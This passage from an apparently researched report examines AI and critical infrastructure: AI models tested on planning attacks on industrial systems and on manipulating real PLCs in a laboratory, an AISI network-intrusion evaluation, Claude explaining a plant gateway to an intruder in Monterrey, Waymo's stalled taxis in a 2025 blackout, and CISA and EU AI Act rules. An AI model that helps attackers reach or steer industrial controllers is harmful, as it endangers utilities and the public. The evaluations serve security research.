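Nobody has publicly claimed the attack, and none of these accounts mentions AI, either among the attackers' tools or in the refrigeration systems. This is only weak evidence that the attackers did not use AI. Investigators could describe Claude's role in Monterrey in detail because they had recovered the intruder's own files, which few investigations have. But an attacker who found these controllers exposed would have had little need for AI to prolong a defrosting cycle.

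### The Frenos test of attack plans

Incidents show little about how AI could help a more ambitious attacker, so several groups have tested models directly. In October 2026, Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, published the largest of these studies, which ran 16,980 tests on ten models. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs.

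*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9% of attempts. Three more models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

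Frenos gave the models information about the targets and asked them to work out the steps towards a set goal. The 90% figure therefore leaves out much of an attacker's work, including finding a target and learning what equipment it has. Frenos said that the plans sometimes skipped essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. It also said the test did not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. A plan with a missing step may still help a skilled attacker, who can fill the gap, but a beginner would probably be unable to carry it out.

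Each model made an average of 252 planning attempts, so chance explains little of the gap between 30% and 90%. The models may have differed in skill, or some may have refused to help. Frenos did not name them, so outsiders cannot check. Frenos has argued that its simple set-up understated what the models could do, which may be true, but it gains customers when utilities worry about AI attacks. Its figures also depend on its own judgement of what counts as workable, so they need support from tests with a clearer measure of success.

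### Attacks on real controllers in a laboratory

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *PLCBench* at universities in China and Britain. They connected four real PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four industrial processes, such as a water tank and a heating system. Each PLC controlled its process in a closed loop, so they could measure the simulated physical effects without damaging any equipment.

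An AI agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some feedback on the state of the process. It had an hour and at most 100 actions to find out the control program, the communication protocol and which stored values controlled what. A run succeeded only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds, as recorded by a system outside the agent's reach. Zhou and colleagues tested five models three times on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, 240 runs in all.

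| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The agents succeeded in 75 of the 240 runs, or 31%. To see where the others failed, the overall rate can be split into three steps:

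$$\frac{75}{240} = \frac{142}{240}\times\frac{137}{142}\times\frac{75}{137} \approx 0.59 \times 0.96 \times 0.55$$

In 142 runs the agent read data from the controller. In 137 of these it then changed a value that the process depended on, and in 75 of those 137 it kept the process in a harmful state. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so changing values may be harder in a well-configured plant.

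Most failures in the last step occurred because the agent could not handle the process. The controller kept correcting what the agent had changed, and some goals required two variables to be in the right range at once. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 11 of 33 succeeded in the hardest process, which had four connected tanks, and 25 of 34 succeeded in the single tank.

In the laboratory, four of the five models usually failed even after changing a relevant value. Together they succeeded in 37 of 97 such runs (38%), while GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 40 (95%). GPT 5.5's advantage was larger in steering the process than in getting access to it, although the other models did the steering mostly on the two easier controllers. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the reconnaissance in the Siemens campaign was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects,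 and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". That was wrong for the other four models in the laboratory.

When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more detailed process readings in 90 matched runs, successes rose from 38 to 57, while the number of agents that could read from the controller did not change. An intruder who can see the operators' detailed screens could therefore cause more damage with the same write access.

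Existing protection did not always prevent harm, because it guarded against extreme values. The simulated heating system, for instance, started forced cooling at 135°C, but the agent's goal was to keep the temperature above 130°C. Agents did so in 20 of the 36 runs in which they changed a relevant value.

The experiment gave the agents a direct connection to the controller, which many attackers never get. It had no operator to notice a rising temperature, no alarm system and no defender to cut the connection. The tank was simulated, so the results cannot show whether a real one would burst or overflow. However, the exposed controllers in the August advisory give attackers the same kind of direct connection. One of the four PLCs in the experiment was a Siemens S7-300, a series on the agencies' list of targets. Agents could read from it in all 60 runs, and GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 12 of its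 attempts on it. Newer models have since outperformed GPT 5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out the stage of an attack that comes before the controller, moving through the network to reach it. Its simulated industrial attack, Cooling Tower, starts with an intruder who already has a foothold. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model got stuck on the office IT part and failed to complete the attack, so the result showed little about its skill with operational technology (OT). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

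AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so AISI does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended system. A small water utility with no security staff may be more like the simulation than like a well-defended system.

### Faster entry or new knowledge

Some security specialists think AI mainly helps attackers get into badly protected systems faster, while others think it is beginning to give attackers the knowledge of industrial equipment that most of them have lacked.

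Official British warnings support the view that AI helps attackers get into systems faster. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems that lacked security updates. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers had used security-testing tools that search for exposed systems and try lists of weak passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the NCSC found that they were exploiting basic weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years, rather than new flaws or even known flaws awaiting an update. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some services went down and some systems were breached.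 The attacks so far were simpler than the ones the NCSC had forecast.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers have used AI tools since at least October to run several stages of an intrusion with little human involvement, and that their targets include critical infrastructure (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*). It told organisations to watch exposed online services, employee and supplier portals and cloud systems. Most of these are ways into office networks, where the Monterrey intruder also started.

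A figure from the NCSC's annual report also seems to support this view. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. But the figure covers how attackers get in, not whether they know what to do when they reach a pump, and most large organisations do not operate pumps.

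To do physical damage on purpose, an attacker must recognise which machine on a network leads to the equipment, be able to send that machine commands it will accept, and know which commands will push the process into a harmful state despite its controller.

The Monterrey intrusion is good evidence that AI can help an attacker identify the right machine. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the password attack was worthless but that identifying the gateway was valuable, because a shortage of people who can do this has limited such attacks. This is persuasive up to a point, since Claude explained what the server was to an intruder who had shown no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT). However, identifying a gateway is still far short of operating the equipment behind it.

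The agencies wrote in their August advisory that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working scripts for industrial systems. A Nozomi specialist told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals. But the scripts used public software libraries for communicating with Siemens controllers, so some of the knowledge was already available to anyone who could program.

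Evidence that AI can work out harmful commands for a particular process comes only from the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues compare their result with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, whose makers had to prepare extensively for one specific plant. They argue that a capable agent can now gain part of the knowledge this required during the attack, by trying changes and watching the response. Their experiment supports this for small processes with one controller. In a real plant, each trial change could alert an operator, and a large process may respond too slowly for an agent to learn much before someone intervenes.

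The entry view better explains the harm done so far. Changing a town's water pressure or prolonging a defrosting cycle takes little knowledge of the process, so attackers needed only exposed devices with weak protection. They could keep causing this kind of harm even if AI never gets better at understanding industrial processes. Attackers' ignorance of a plant's process protects it only against more elaborate damage, and GPT 5.5's results suggest that this protection is weakening.

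The NCSC expects that by 2028 someone will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, techUK's summary of the NCSC's annual review. NCSC head Richard Horne attributed an expected rise in incidents to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a much larger scale, as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

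Larger-scale attacks matter most for small operators, which could once hope that attackers would ignore them. Thapa and colleagues expect frontier AI to lower attackers' costs, increase their number and leave defenders less time to respond. Unusual controllers have also offered some protection, because few attackers knew how to communicate with them. In laboratory tests, three of the five models never found the Mitsubishi controller's communication service in a combined 36 runs. GPT 5.5 found it in 7 of 12 runs and caused lasting harm in 6 of those.

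## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco left driverless taxis standing in intersections and blocking ambulances and fire engines. The taxis belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The disruption did not require an intruder, unlike the attacks on water utilities and supermarkets.

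### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The fire broke out at the Mission Substation of PG&E, the city's electricity supplier. Investigators working for PG&E concluded that moisture and dirt had most likely caused a piece of equipment to fail, as Rodríguez (2026) reports in *New report shows what caused San Francisco's blackout in December*. PG&E had noticed damage to an insulating board at the substation in November. According to T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers* (2025), the power went out at about 1:09 pm, and two hours later roughly 130,000 customers were without electricity. That was about a third of the city. By 7 am the next day, PG&E had reconnected all but 21,000 of them.

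A power cut on this scale was foreseeable. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, a fire at the same substation on 20 December 2003 cut power to more than 100,000 customers.

Without power, many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the car first asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and stays where it is until they answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks when it was first deploying its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

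On 20 December Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But Waymo (2026) told the CPUC, which regulates driverless taxi services, that the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at intersections. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to park or return to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

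Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area affected by the power cut. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The total overstates the trouble at dark traffic signals because it includes stops in ordinary traffic. Waymo gave no figure for a normal day to compare it with.

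SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks 42 is an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. The city's records show that firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was in their way, and that dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 pm. The two accounts are compatible, since a few stuck cars can seriously hinder a fire crew while being a minor problem for the fleet.

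### Three hundred requests a minute

An invented example shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose a company has 900 cars on the road, and each needs an answer from remote staff once every 15 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked lorry. That makes 60 requests a minute, well within the capacity of staff who can answer 100. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about √60, or 8, and exceeds 100 in less than one minute in a million. After a year of this, a manager would probably think the company was overstaffed.

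Then the power fails, and every three minutes each car reaches a signal that it needs to check. The cars now send 300 requests a minute, and the backlog starts growing by 200 a minute. If that continued, 2,000 requests would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request would wait 20 minutes.

It doesn't continue, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Let *N* be the number of cars, *d* the minutes each one drives between requests, μ the number of requests staff can answer per minute, and *Q* the number of cars waiting. The backlog stops growing when the cars still driving send only as many requests as the staff can answer:

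$$\frac{N-Q}{d} = \mu \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = N - \mu d$$

With these numbers, *Q* is 900 − 100 × 3, or 600. Two thirds of the fleet is standing still at any moment, and each car waits six minutes for every three it drives. Most of the damage is done within the first few minutes:

| Minutes since the power failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 1.7 minutes |
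| 3 | 380 | 3.8 minutes |
| 6 | 520 | 5.2 minutes |
| 10 | 580 | 5.8 minutes |

Doubling the staff would still leave 300 cars waiting. Taking 600 cars off the road would clear the queue with no extra staff, as would changing the software so that each car sent a request only once every nine minutes. But the cars cannot leave the road immediately, because they have to drive back past the same unlit traffic signals. The SFMTA received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

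The real numbers were smaller, and they don't fully explain the backlog. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place before the suspension, they would have averaged about 25 a minute, and a one-minute check for each would have kept about 25 operators busy. The checks may have taken much longer or come in a short burst, or only a few of the 70 operators may have been on duty. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Waymo declined to give the hearing key details, including how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

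Waymo said at the hearing that requests came in a burst because its cars met more dark traffic signals as the outage went on. Nightfall may also have reduced the cars' confidence in what they detected. Mobile phone networks failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection cannot get an answer from remote staff, however many are on duty, although Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests.

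This required neither an attack nor an ordinary error in any component. By Waymo's account, the cars recognised most dark signals correctly and asked for help when they were unsure, as designed. As far as is known, the remote staff answered correctly but late. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo had designed its checks as if cars would need help at different times, but the power cut made many need it at once. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem. An attacker could cause the same result by cutting power to the traffic signals, without access to Waymo's systems.

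### One failure reaching another

Waymo's own facilities also lost electricity, so at about 3 pm the company began sending some cars back. It depended on PG&E for information as well. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo decided to suspend the service at around the time PG&E's estimates of when the power would return proved too optimistic. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended it as soon as the cars started having trouble.

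The stopped cars then added to the work of the emergency services, which were already under strain. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. They also had to make 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was overloaded for much the same reason as the remote staff, because an emergency prompts many requests for help at once.

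An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading for a burning building near Grant Avenue. While a dispatcher was on hold about that car, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about it, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Stopped Waymos also held up city buses and trams in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes.

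The car that firefighters moved at 2:20 pm was blocking the way to the fire that had caused the power cut. They lost little time, but in a worse case stopped cars could delay the crews restoring power, which would keep the traffic signals dark and the cars stopped for longer.

### Is stopping safe?

For one car at one intersection, stopping when in doubt is a sensible rule, because a stationary car is unlikely to kill anyone. Waymo also says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Problems in 2026 involved the opposite error, in which a car keeps going when it should stop. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, a software fault in 3,791 Waymo vehicles could let a car slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles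 barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Stopping, however, mostly causes problems for other people, and these grow with the number of cars. Drivers can usually get round one stopped car, but two side by side may close a street. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. The SFMTA worries most about an earthquake, in which stopped cars could block fire engines and evacuation routes.

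In a power cut, the complaint about stopped cars is stronger than the defence of them, because the defence assumes a short wait. Waiting ten seconds at a dark signal reduces the risk of a collision and causes little delay. After ten minutes in a traffic lane, waiting protects nobody, and the passenger would be at least as safe at the kerb. When an industrial plant's main controller fails, a simpler automatic one can often take over, but these cars handed over to people who were too busy to answer. A car that gets no answer within about a minute needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as pulling over, though it may find no room in a traffic jam.

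Waymo's cars now receive information about regional outages so that they can cross dark traffic signals "more decisively", with fewer checks. The company therefore seems to accept a little more risk at each crossing in return for fewer blocked streets.

### Floods and fireworks

Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so the software in cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage. The company also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner. At the March hearing it described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The fire and emergency departments had recommended feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this.

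Most of these changes prepare Waymo for another power cut, but the next two mass stoppages in San Francisco had other causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that during the 4 July celebrations in 2026, cars idled in gridlock until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours. On 18 November, 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, nearly as much as in an average November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five Waymos stopped in flooded streets. One passenger sat at an intersection for half an hour before remote staff moved the car into the right-hand lane. Marking a blackout region or setting an alert that counts requests about dark signals would not have helped in either case.

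Waymo responded sooner to the November storms than it had to the power cut. It tracked the first storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and suspended the service shortly after 11 am. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company stopped at 4 am on 23 November, before the next storm, partly to keep routes clear for emergency crews. Stopping early reduces *N* in the queue calculation before the requests arrive. It is probably the most reliable remedy when the weather forecast gives a day's notice, but a substation fire or an earthquake gives none.

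### What regulators have asked for

Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote staff.

San Francisco cannot regulate driverless taxis, so the SFMTA asked the CPUC to require companies to write emergency plans scaled to their fleets, test them in exercises with public agencies, and report the number, length and location of their vehicles' stops to local authorities. In response to CPUC questions, Waymo said the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current review of the rules. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers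 and blackout timeline* (2026), the company had at first refused to disclose even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. It gave the figure three weeks later. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on emergency planning, though the review remains open.

Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has required driverless taxi companies to run a hotline on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. It also lets police issue citations for driverless cars and sets rules for keeping them out of emergency areas (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). From 2028, Senate Bill 1246 will allow fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and will require stronger support from operators (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi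 Law 2028*).

If these laws had applied in December 2025, they would have covered the 53-minute call and possibly the delayed ambulance. They address the queue less directly. A company could answer every hotline call in 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited for confirmation, and most of those cars would move on long before the 30 minutes were up. The SFMTA's proposal addresses the queue more directly, because a plan that matches the size of the fleet would have to state how many cars the company could help if they all needed it within a few minutes.

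## Government guidance and the EU AI Act

CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) and the EU AI Act both deal with AI across critical infrastructure. CISA published the voluntary guidance in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The EU AI Act is a binding law whose main requirements for critical infrastructure apply from December 2027.

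To illustrate the requirements in each text, suppose a town's water utility buys a program that forecasts demand every 15 minutes and recommends pump speeds that maintain pressure with as little electricity as possible. An operator accepts or rejects each recommendation.

### The joint guidance

CISA and its partners group their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider whether operational technology needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

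Under the first two principles, the water utility would train its operators to check the adviser's output against other evidence, such as a separate gauge or the vibration of a pump. It would also compare the adviser with simpler tools, such as a fixed pumping schedule. If it still wanted AI, it would ask the vendor where the model runs and whether it works without a constant internet connection, and insist on being able to switch off the AI features. Under the third principle, it would test the adviser on separate equipment, then with real controllers attached, and only then in the plant.

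The guidance lists both model drift and cyberattack as risks to safety and to the availability of the plant. CISA recommends secure development, careful integration and testing to protect against attacks. It recommends monitoring after installation to catch drift, which makes sense because earlier tests cannot detect later changes. The adviser's operators would log its inputs and outputs and run statistical checks for unusual recommendations. CISA also recommends continually updating models with new plant data. It warns about poisoning elsewhere in the guidance, but does not discuss how an attacker could use those updates to poison the model.

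CISA writes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. The misreported voltage drop in the tests by Tsybina and colleagues lends this some support. Models have improved since the agencies wrote the advice. But a utility also needs to explain a decision after an accident, and CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are good enough for OT. The warning covers safety decisions, so it does not apply to a language model that only drafts a maintenance report.

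CISA also wants plants to push data out to AI systems instead of letting those systems connect inwards. A server inside the water plant would send copies of the tank levels and pressures over a one-way link to a server outside, where the adviser would read them. An intruder who took over the adviser could corrupt its recommendations but could not use it to reach the pumps. In Monterrey, by contrast, the server between the office and the plant had a login page that an intruder could attack. Recommendations cannot return over a one-way link, so an operator has to enter them by hand. The link also does not protect against readings that were already false when they left the plant.

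CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. The pump adviser is consistent with this advice as long as an operator enters the settings. The utility should also decide in advance how poor the adviser's output may become before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance leaves these thresholds to the utility. The fallback could be the old schedule, which switches pumps on and off according to the tank level. Staff must still know how to run it, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills.

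### When AI counts as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only optimise performance or improve efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

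The European Commission interprets the law narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft dates from May, before the amendments became law, and is not binding. Under the draft, a safety component in critical infrastructure must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes tools that only inform or optimise. A system also counts only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. Adding human approval does not change the class, because the class depends on the system's purpose.

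On this reading, the pump adviser is probably not high-risk, since its purpose is to save electricity. But if it recommends too little pumping, the pressure falls and dirty water may seep into cracked pipes. Under the amended Act, an adviser whose failure would endanger health loses the exemption for optimisation.

An AI system's classification may depend on the rest of the plant, because the Commission recommends considering whether a backup would prevent the harm. If a programmable logic controller (PLC) starts a standby pump whenever the pressure drops below a limit, a bad recommendation from the AI system mostly wastes electricity. Without that PLC, the only protection is the operator's attention, which the Commission does not accept as a reason for a lower class.

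The vendor has to settle this before selling the product, often without knowing the buyer's plant or whether the buyer is on a member state's list of critical entities. The Commission suggests that a utility can demand compliance in its contract without revealing that it is on the list. The vendor could also state in the instructions that the adviser requires independent protection against low pressure. A general clause excluding high-risk uses fails if the vendor's own marketing promotes them, according to a law firm's summary, ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

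The draft could also discourage vendors from adding safety features. It classes an AI pressure sensor for monitoring a water network as high-risk, so adding a warning of dangerously low pressure to the adviser might bring the whole product under the rules.

Most of the forecasting models in the earlier cases would fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission's draft examples for electricity exclude programs that forecast demand to optimise the grid and programs that warn a control centre of a coming outage. They also exclude forecasts of grid imbalances whose errors could affect stability, because the link to harm is indirect. This is defensible for a forecast like PJM's in December 2022, since plant breakdowns and dispatchers' decisions came between the error and any blackout. It is harder to reconcile with the draft's treatment of a real-time translation tool for transport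 staff, which the Commission considers high-risk because control centres and drivers must understand each other.

The draft excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity but includes AI that detects abnormal operation which could directly lead to physical harm. A neural network that detects attacks might therefore fall under the rules if a vendor sold it as a fault alarm, but not if the vendor sold it as protection against hackers.

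### What Article 15 requires

If the pump adviser is high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The vendor must state the accuracy, and the measure used, in the instructions. The adviser must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. If it continues to learn in use, the vendor must guard against feedback loops, such as learning from pump settings that operators chose only because the adviser had recommended them. The adviser must also resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, with measures against poisoning and adversarial inputs where appropriate. The July amendments left this article unchanged.

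Article 15 therefore covers both faults and attacks, but it gives no figure for how large a disturbance the system must withstand. Suppose the pumps deliver water at 3.5 bar, and friction in the pipes uses up 1 bar on the way to the furthest street when demand matches the forecast. Friction losses rise roughly with the square of the flow, so if *q* is actual demand and *q*₀ the forecast, the pressure in that street is

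$$p = 3.5 - 1.0\left(\frac{q}{q_0}\right)^2$$

The utility wants at least 2 bar everywhere. With demand 10% above the forecast, the street gets 2.3 bar. At 20% above, it gets 2.06 bar, and at 30%, only 1.8 bar.

A vendor that tested forecast errors of up to 20% could truthfully report that the pressure never fell below the limit. Whether to test up to 30% is a matter of judgement. A 20% test looks generous if the largest error in the utility's records is 12%, but a fire crew opening hydrants on a hot evening might cause an error above 20%, and so might an attacker who falsifies the demand data. Robustness scores like those of Tjhay and colleagues measure how badly a system copes with a disturbance, but someone has to choose the disturbance. The vendor would help the utility more by reporting the breaking point, an error of about 22%. The utility could compare that with its records and decide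 what its standby pump has to cover.

No single figure for the size of the test disturbance could suit the EU AI Act, which also covers exam marking and recruitment. But Article 43 lets vendors of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, so the same company chooses the size of the disturbance, runs the test and declares the result. National authorities can check afterwards.

### Later dates and missing standards

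The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a vendor that follows them benefits from a presumption that it complies with the law. They were late. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay, together with slow progress in setting up national authorities, as the reason for postponing the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The new dates are:

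| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems already in use that are intended for public authorities |

These dates do not depend on the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension. If the standards are not ready by December 2027, the pump adviser's vendor will have to decide for itself what "appropriate" robustness means and defend its choice. The Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply.

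Under the amendments, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. No equivalent provision exists for robustness against drift.

Except for systems intended for public authorities, those already on the market fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the date that applies to them. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells its first pump adviser in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the requirements. The article that grants the exemption does not define a significant change or mention retraining. A vendor worried about losing the exemption might therefore delay a redesign that its customers need to cope with changed conditions.

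Other standards help only partly. CISA found in 2025 that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and pointed utilities to three documents on AI security from ETSI, a European standards body. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* describes two ISO/IEC documents from 2024 that are more relevant to OT. One covers AI in safety-related functions, including the use of conventional safety equipment around AI-controlled machinery, and the other covers how to keep a system observable and transfer control to a person. Neither gives the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

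In the United States, CISA refers utilities to NIST's general AI framework. NIST is planning a version for critical infrastructure, called a profile, but the concept note by Sheh and Stanley is only a first step towards it.

### Duties for the pump adviser

The table compares the two texts, assuming that the adviser is high-risk.

| | Joint guidance (voluntary) | AI Act (binding) | Left to judgement |
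|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | List of AI components; log of inputs and outputs | Technical file; instructions with the tested accuracy and robustness; automatic logs, which the utility keeps for at least six months | Which conditions the instructions should warn about |
| Testing | On separate equipment first, then in the plant | Against measures and thresholds that the vendor sets beforehand | Kinds and sizes of disturbance |
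| Monitoring | Checks for drift and odd outputs; regular reviews | Vendor's monitoring plan; the utility watches the system and reports problems | How much drift to accept before retraining or switching off |
| Human control | A person in the loop for active control | Trained staff with the authority to override or stop the system | How much time and independent information they need |
| Fallback | Return to conventional or manual operation below set thresholds | Backup plans as one way to achieve robustness | Where the thresholds lie and how often staff practise |

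Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, vendors must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents.

The guidance and the Act would work better together. The guidance explains how a utility should arrange its network and its fallback, which the Act covers in little detail. The Act requires the vendor to hand over test results, which a small utility relying on voluntary guidance might not be able to get.

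### Human oversight in a crisis

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the utility must assign this human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Critics doubt that human overseers can do the job in a crisis. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* summarises research showing that stress and too much information cause people to make more mistakes, notice less and tolerate less complexity. AI can add to the load with a stream of alerts. Human help can also run out, as the backlog of confirmation requests at Waymo shows.

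Even in normal operation, most alarms about the pump adviser's recommendations could be false. The adviser makes 96 recommendations a day, or about 35,000 a year. If one in a thousand is unsafe, and a checking program flags 95% of the unsafe ones and 1% of the others, the program would raise about 33 justified alarms a year and 350 false ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine, and an operator used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a genuine one. CISA advises utilities to compare false alarms with real problems in this way.

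The paper's reply is to match the kind of oversight to the task. It describes four arrangements:

- AI acts alone, within fixed safety limits, where people are too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds.
- AI acts while a person watches and can intervene, as in steady routine operation.
- AI proposes and a person must approve, as in restoring service after a failure.
- People set the goals and limits, and AI works only inside them, as in a large crisis.

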